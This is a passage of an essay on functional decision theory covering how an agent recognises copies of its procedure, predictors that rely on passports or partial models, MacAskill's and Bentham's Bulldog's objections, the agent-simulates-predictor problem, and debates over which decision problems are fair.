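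Without a shared list, each program must draw its own random numbers, and the simulated programs no longer agree about the round. The paper shows that a modified program can still sustain more outcomes than Oesterheld's original, even with two players. If each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's move, as in the three-player game, the modified program can sustain all the outcomes that a repeated game would suggest. The paper also proves that, in general, simulation without shared randomness can't sustain everything that Tennenholtz's code comparison can. Exactly which outcomes it can sustain is an open question.

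## What if the predictor does not run the agent's procedure?

The opponents in the last section had A's complete code, and either ran it or proved things about it. Most real predictors, such as a friend guessing that someone will take one box, do neither. The six steps can substitute x only for a call to A or something equivalent to one. If there isn't one, the agent has to work out whether the prediction varies with x at all.

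### Copies written differently

Suppose the predictor P runs a program B, written by a different programmer, that always returns what the agent's procedure A returns. The agent searches the world program for A's text and finds only the call that produces its own act, so it treats the prediction as a constant and takes both boxes. B also returns "both", so the opaque box is empty.

To avoid this, the agent would need a test for whether two programs compute the same function, and there is no general test. To see why, take any program H and any input i, and write:

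```
B(situation):
    run H on i
    return A(situation)
```

If H stops on i, B returns whatever A returns; otherwise B runs forever. So B matches A exactly when H stops on i, and a test that could tell whether any two programs match would also solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

Henry Rice proved a broader result, now called Rice's theorem, in 1953. It covers properties of what a program computes, as opposed to its text or running time. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can always tell which programs have it. "Computes the same function as A" is one such property.

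Considering only programs that always stop doesn't help if there are infinitely many possible inputs. Let B(n) run H on i for n steps, then return the opposite of A(n) if H has stopped and A(n) if it hasn't. B always stops, but it matches A on every input only if H never stops on i. With a finite list of inputs, the agent could in principle try them all.

An agent in Newcomb's problem needs to know about only one input, its present situation. But it can't run A on that input, because it is still working out what A returns. Agreement on one input would also be too weak a test, as the earlier example of the number of boxes on the table showed.

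The agent can still recognise many copies by reasoning about how they differ. A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critique that the blogger Bentham's Bulldog published in June 2026, gives an example. Two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma run the same procedure, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Their programs are in two languages that differ only in swapping capital and small letters. The player in the red room can reason like this:

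1. Suppose my procedure cooperates here. Then there is a step-by-step record of the computation, and it ends in "cooperate".
2. Swap "red" and "blue" throughout the record. If the code treats the colours alike, this gives a valid record of my procedure cooperating in the blue room.
3. Translating a program between the two languages never changes what it returns, so the other player cooperates too.

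The same steps work for "defect". The player now knows that the two outputs match, without knowing what they are, and can use one x for both.

People also have cruder methods of comparing processes. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a reply to the critique from July 2026, lists them roughly from most to least certain. Programmers know that two sorting methods return the same list even though they work differently. If we can't see inside a process, we can test it on many inputs and look for one where its output differs from ours. A match on the inputs that matter may be enough, as with two thermostats that share no parts but both switch the heating on below the set temperature.

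The reply builds these methods into a version of FDT. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. It then looks for processes that probably match its own, and departs from CDT's recommendation only if a match gives another choice a higher expected payoff. Suppose the agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, gives probability w to the other player being a copy, and expects a player who isn't a copy to defect. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 3w and defecting has a payoff of 1, so the agent cooperates if w is above one third.

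An agent that treats every copy it fails to identify as an unrelated agent will sometimes miss chances to cooperate. In the reply, this is acceptable because an agent that assumed it could identify every copy could run into contradictions. For example, someone could write an opponent that makes the opposite move to A's if A classifies it as a copy and the same move if A doesn't, so that either classification is wrong.

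### A world without labels

All these examples specify in advance which parts of the world are programs. A commenter objected to this on *Formalizing Timeless Decision Theory*, the third post of orthonormal's 2012 series. The agent in that post is given a world already divided into itself, the other agents, and a game that the commenter called "dumb matter". The commenter thought that the world doesn't divide this cleanly, and that anyone who takes this approach should at least acknowledge the problem of recognising oneself and others and explain how an agent might solve it in principle. A later reader noticed that the comment had received no response and asked whether orthonormal had answered it elsewhere.

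For example, a shop's rival might set prices with a spreadsheet that copies some of the shop's prices, and a manager might override it on busy days. It isn't clear whether the spreadsheet is another agent or inert matter, and some of its contents are the shop's own output. Tools for comparing programs can't help until someone decides where one program ends and another begins.

### Predicting from a passport

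A predictor may also contain no copy of the agent's procedure. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) points out that a predictor only needs to do better than chance, so it could use past behaviour, or nationality if Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. He argues that most possible predictors don't run or represent the agent's algorithm, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. The appeal of one-boxing was supposed to motivate FDT, but that appeal never seemed to depend on how the predictor works.

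Suppose equal numbers of Scots and English people play, 90% of the Scots take one box, and 90% of the English take both. The predictor looks only at passports and fills the opaque box for every Scot.

| | Share who are Scottish | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 90% | $900,000 |
| Two-boxers | 10% | $101,000 |

These are exactly the averages we would get from a predictor that runs each player's procedure and is right 90% of the time. But the passport predictor's line in the world program reads "predicted = 1 if the passport is Scottish, otherwise 2", and there is nowhere in it to put x. The payoffs are:

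| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| A Scot | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| An English player | $0 | $1,000 |

A Scot who takes both boxes gets the million and the extra $1,000. One-boxers are richer on average here only because more of them are Scottish. So FDT's advice to take both boxes seems right, and the averages that favored one-boxing are misleading. Abram Demski had already made this reply to MacAskill, who answered that accepting it gives up much of FDT's original motivation. It does give up the simple argument that one-boxers leave rich, and the remaining argument applies only when the prediction varies with the agent's output.

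Demski also thinks that a national tendency might vary slightly with the output. Suppose 10% of Scots read a fairy tale as children that influences how they and the agent choose. If the agent's reasoning came out differently, theirs might too. If the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who one-box, a change of 10 percentage points is worth $100,000 to the agent, far more than the $1,000 it would give up. If the predictor only considers what most Scots do, and 80% of them two-box, the change is worth nothing because most would still two-box.

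### Can a tiny change in the predictor flip the choice?

MacAskill's next objection concerns predictors that fall between a passport check and a simulation. Suppose a physical process S, such as a brain lesion, makes people one-box and also puts money in their opaque box. FDT treats this like the gum-chewer's gene and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that another agent examines S, sees that it will make someone one-box, and fills the box. FDT's supporters will presumably want to one-box. MacAskill finds it arbitrary that routing the same influence through an agent should matter so much. If we gradually made S more like a predictor, FDT's advice would also switch at some point, and he thinks it very implausible that a tiny physical change could affect what it is rational to do.

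Demski answers in the comments that every theory has switches like this. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change can reverse their ranking. CDT's advice can also switch when the agent becomes slightly more confident about what causes what.

We can check this reply with the threshold from Lewis's table of hypotheses. If w is the probability that the prediction follows the agent's output, the advice switches at w = 0.001. Near that point the two options are worth almost the same, so an agent who chooses wrongly loses very little. But this assumes that w changes smoothly. If "runs my procedure" is a yes-or-no fact and the agent knows the answer, two nearly identical predictors can differ in whether one-boxing loses $1,000 or gains $999,000 compared with two-boxing. Demski's comparison doesn't make that jump less odd.

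The link between the prediction and the agent's procedure would have to come in degrees, and it plausibly does. Suppose someone raises the amount in the transparent box from $1,000 to $1,500,000, so that anyone who likes money takes both boxes. A predictor that simulates the players changes its forecasts, but one that relies on the nationality in their passports still expects Scots to take one box. Predictors in between will respond to some changes in the problem and miss others. *Pragmatic FDT* likewise recommends testing predictors with randomised trials, to find out whether they track the decision itself or only something correlated with it.

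In the same reply, the advice changes more than once as predictors improve. The reply recommends taking both boxes against the passport predictor, and usually against a perceptive person who goes by gut feeling. That person's guess is really connected to how the agent decides, but gut feeling is limited. The agent would like to signal that it will take one box only if the person is sharp enough to see that it will, which is hard to convey without saying it. So the agent usually takes both boxes, and the person correctly predicts this. Against a full simulation, the reply recommends taking one box. If the agent becomes sharp enough to detect whether it is in the simulation, the best policy is to take one box when simulated and both when real, which earns $1,001,000.

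### Are two calculators running the same program?

MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that displays a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours does. The foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer if the sign has its usual meaning, but the same answer as ours if the sign means the opposite there. He sees no fact that would settle which interpretation is right, so he concludes that FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice.

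According to *Pragmatic FDT*, the agent doesn't need to settle whether the predictor runs its procedure. If the agent has two calculators and a fixed rule for translating the inputs and outputs of one into those of the other, it can use either to learn what the other will show. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, it doesn't matter whether the predictor writes "1" or "–1" for one-boxing, as long as the agent knows which one fills the box.

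But almost any process matches any other if the translation between them is contrived enough. MacAskill suggests that part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm, in which case supposing a different output would mean supposing a different economy as well. *Pragmatic FDT* answers that a match counts only if the agent can understand it and gain by acting on it, and that nobody has proposed such a match between a brain and the economy. This is a good practical answer, because a translation that can be written only after seeing what both processes did doesn't help the agent predict what the economy will do next.

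Bentham's Bulldog raises a harder version of the problem. He argues that even a good predictor will probably run an algorithm similar to the agent's, not the same one. FDT's advice then depends on whether the predictor's algorithm would have had a different output if the agent's had, when both outputs are mathematically fixed. He thinks that question has no answer, so FDT gives no advice even in the standard problem.

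Demski concedes that the difficulty would seem damning if some other approach avoided it, but he doesn't think any does. In his view, causal decision theorists face it too, because a physical world that follows mathematical laws is a mathematical object. *Pragmatic FDT* gives each match a probability to avoid needing a theory of impossible suppositions. That lets an agent act, but the agent still has to assume that changing its own output changes the matching output, and a causal decision theorist rejects that assumption even for an exact copy.

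### A predictor that models only part of a person

Soares argues that FDT can apply to people even though no one can simulate a whole human being, because a predictor only has to model the part of a person that makes the decision. In his example, a predictor can't work out what someone will draw on a whiteboard but can easily work out whether they will one-box. The drawing depends on the person's mood, memories and recent thoughts, while the choice of boxes may depend only on a short calculation about payoffs that many other people could also carry out.

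On this view, the placeholder stands for the output of that short calculation, not everything the person does. Soares compares two people who recognise that they are in a game where both do best by cooperating. Neither controls the other, but they do the same calculation, and it determines what both choose. If they had to draw identical pictures instead, that shared calculation wouldn't be enough to make the pictures match.

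Soares admits that this suits some people better than others. Someone still torn between decision theories draws on their personality and on whatever arguments they have just heard, so a predictor would have to model much more of that person.

A predictor can also run the whole procedure but give it a different input. In MacAskill's case, the agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. The predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. She left a note saying that the simulation took Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. MacAskill says that FDT recommends Left, since an agent whose procedure outputs "Left" almost never faces a bomb.

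A commenter pointed out that this depends on what the simulated agent saw. If it saw no bomb, its input differed from the real agent's, and the two calls need separate variables. The best policy is then to take Left on seeing no bomb, which keeps the box safe, and Right on seeing one. A single x covers both calls only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb, and in that case the recommendation is as strange as MacAskill says.

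### When the agent can run the predictor

In the first section, the predictor had more computing time than the agent. Reversing this gives a problem called "agent simulates predictor". The predictor P now has a limited number of steps, N, and doesn't run A:

```
P(A):
    for N steps, search for a proof that A() == 1
    return 1 if there is one, otherwise 2
```

P's code contains A's text but no call to A, so there is nothing for x to replace. The agent has far more than N steps and can simply run P to the end. Suppose it does this first and then solves for x:

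1. Run P and write down the result, r.
2. Put r in the line for the prediction and x in the line for the act.
3. Output the x with the higher payoff.

As in the earlier case where A simplified before substituting, evaluating P removes x from the prediction, so the agent takes both boxes whether r is 1 or 2. P can prove this in a few lines, without running anything, because the three steps give the same output for either value of r. P therefore finds no proof that A takes one box, and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000, while the program "return 1" would have got $1,000,000. Demski agrees that simple formal versions of theories like FDT fail here.

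*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a game of Slepnev's in which a weaker player can exploit this. A human and an agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each is paid their own number, and otherwise both get nothing. If the agent simulates the human and sees the number h, its best reply is 10 − h. A human who understands this rule writes 9 and leaves the agent with 1, without having to simulate the agent.

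One proposed answer is for the agent to choose how much to compute. Suppose P takes 10,000 steps, and the agent needs 500 to see that P is trying to prove what A outputs. If it stops between those two points, it knows that the prediction depends on its procedure but doesn't yet know the prediction, so it can still put x in both places. But the right stopping point differs between predictors. An agent that stops too early won't notice the predictor, and stopping also rules out calculations it may need for other parts of the problem.

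The agent doesn't strictly need to stop, because the harm comes from acting on P's result, not from knowing it. It could choose a policy early, after those 500 steps, that specifies what it will do on each result of its later calculations. LessWrong's list of posts on the problem, *Agent Simulates Predictor*, includes Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. Here, running P is like looking into a transparent box. The policy "take one box whatever P returns" is easy for P to verify, so the box is full. The agent can then run P, learn that the million is there, and still leave the $1,000.

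This policy can use later calculations for other purposes, such as checking a sum. But the agent has to decide early, when it knows least, which results to act on. A mistake in its early beliefs then stays in the policy, even if later calculation would expose it.

Choosing early also leads to races. In the number game, an agent that settles on 5 whatever the simulation shows gives the human a reason to write 5. Settling on 9 would be better for the agent if the human then wrote 1. But the human may have settled on 9 as well, in which case both get nothing.

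### When the payoff depends on how the agent decides

In "agent simulates predictor", two programs that both return 1 can receive different payoffs, because P may be able to prove what one of them does but not the other. The payoff then isn't a function of the output alone. A world program can do this more directly:

```
U():
    if the text of A is "return 1": return 100
    if A() == 1: return 0
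    return 10
```

The program "return 1" gets 100 here, but a longer program that also returns 1 gets 0. So no function U(x) can give the payoff for output x, because U(1) would have to be both 100 and 0. An agent that uses the six steps can treat its own text as fixed, in which case the first line is false and the agent chooses 10 over 0. But no output would have earned it 100, and only whoever wrote the program could have changed that.

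FDT's supporters exclude such cases by limiting their claim that FDT does best to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in that problem. Yudkowsky and Soares also require the agent's beliefs to be accurate. They argue that without some restriction, comparing theories is pointless, because for any theory someone can invent a mind reader who pays a million dollars to everyone except that theory's followers.

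Yudkowsky and Soares admit that fairness is hard to define. Suppose someone keeps a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. For any other agent, the copy's action is fixed, so the payoff depends only on what that agent does. Fiona always acts as her copy does, so she is punished whatever she chooses, even though nobody checks which decision theory she uses. Yudkowsky and Soares would compare her result with that of a CDT agent who faces a copy of itself, but they don't know how to convert problems this way in general.

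*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, another reply to Bentham's Bulldog, defends the restriction by symmetry. It considers "Newcomb's Revenge", in which the agent may take or leave $1,000 and also gets $1,000,000 if a simulation of it two-boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent that knows about this arrangement, in the simulation as well as outside, takes the money in both places and gets $1,001,000. It does badly only if the simulated agent believes that it faces the ordinary problem. But if simulators may deceive agents, there is also a mirror-image problem, "Newcomb's Apology", that pays the million for one-boxing in the simulation:

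| | FDT agent | CDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Revenge, with deception | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Apology, with deception | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $1,002,000 | $1,002,000 |

If the two problems are equally likely, they cancel out, so only problems without deception can distinguish the theories. The same argument applies to predictors who pay people for following a particular theory.

Critics reply that Newcomb's problem is unfair too. One commenter argued that its predictor punishes people for choosing the most useful option in the situation they are in. If so, a reversed version of the problem should favor the CDT agent enough to offset its loss in the original. The obvious candidate is a predictor who fills the opaque box only for two-boxers, but FDT and CDT agents both take both boxes in that case and get $1,001,000, so the CDT agent gains no advantage. Another commenter made a similar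 point, that FDT recommends two-boxing as soon as one-boxing becomes a bad idea.

The symmetry argument still depends on equal weights, which nothing guarantees. Bentham's Bulldog jokes that, in the actual world, adopting FDT makes academic philosophers think you are silly. A commenter questions the assumption that agents know which simulations they might be in, because someone who simulates an agent to test it has a reason to deceive it.

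Schwarz objects that "depends on the agent's behaviour" has no neutral meaning. If it means that the behaviour is evidence about the outcome, evidential decision theory will often do better than FDT. If it means what FDT's supporters want it to mean, they have designed the test to suit their theory. MacAskill similarly thinks that winning in a class of problems nobody can define is a weak argument for FDT.

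Demski thinks the class can be defined. He proposes drawing each problem as a one-player game tree of chance events and choices, with a payoff at the end of each branch. Such a tree can't include a rule about which theory the player follows, so it can't represent an unfair problem. The best agent is then the one whose policy has the highest average payoff, judged from the start of the tree. Demski grants that this leaves out multiplayer games and agents that are unsure about mathematics.

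To include Newcomb's predictor in the tree, the modeler has to draw the prediction as one of the player's own choices, made with the same information as the actual choice. A causal decision theorist can instead draw it as a chance event that comes before the choice and doesn't depend on it. In that tree, the best policy is to take both boxes.
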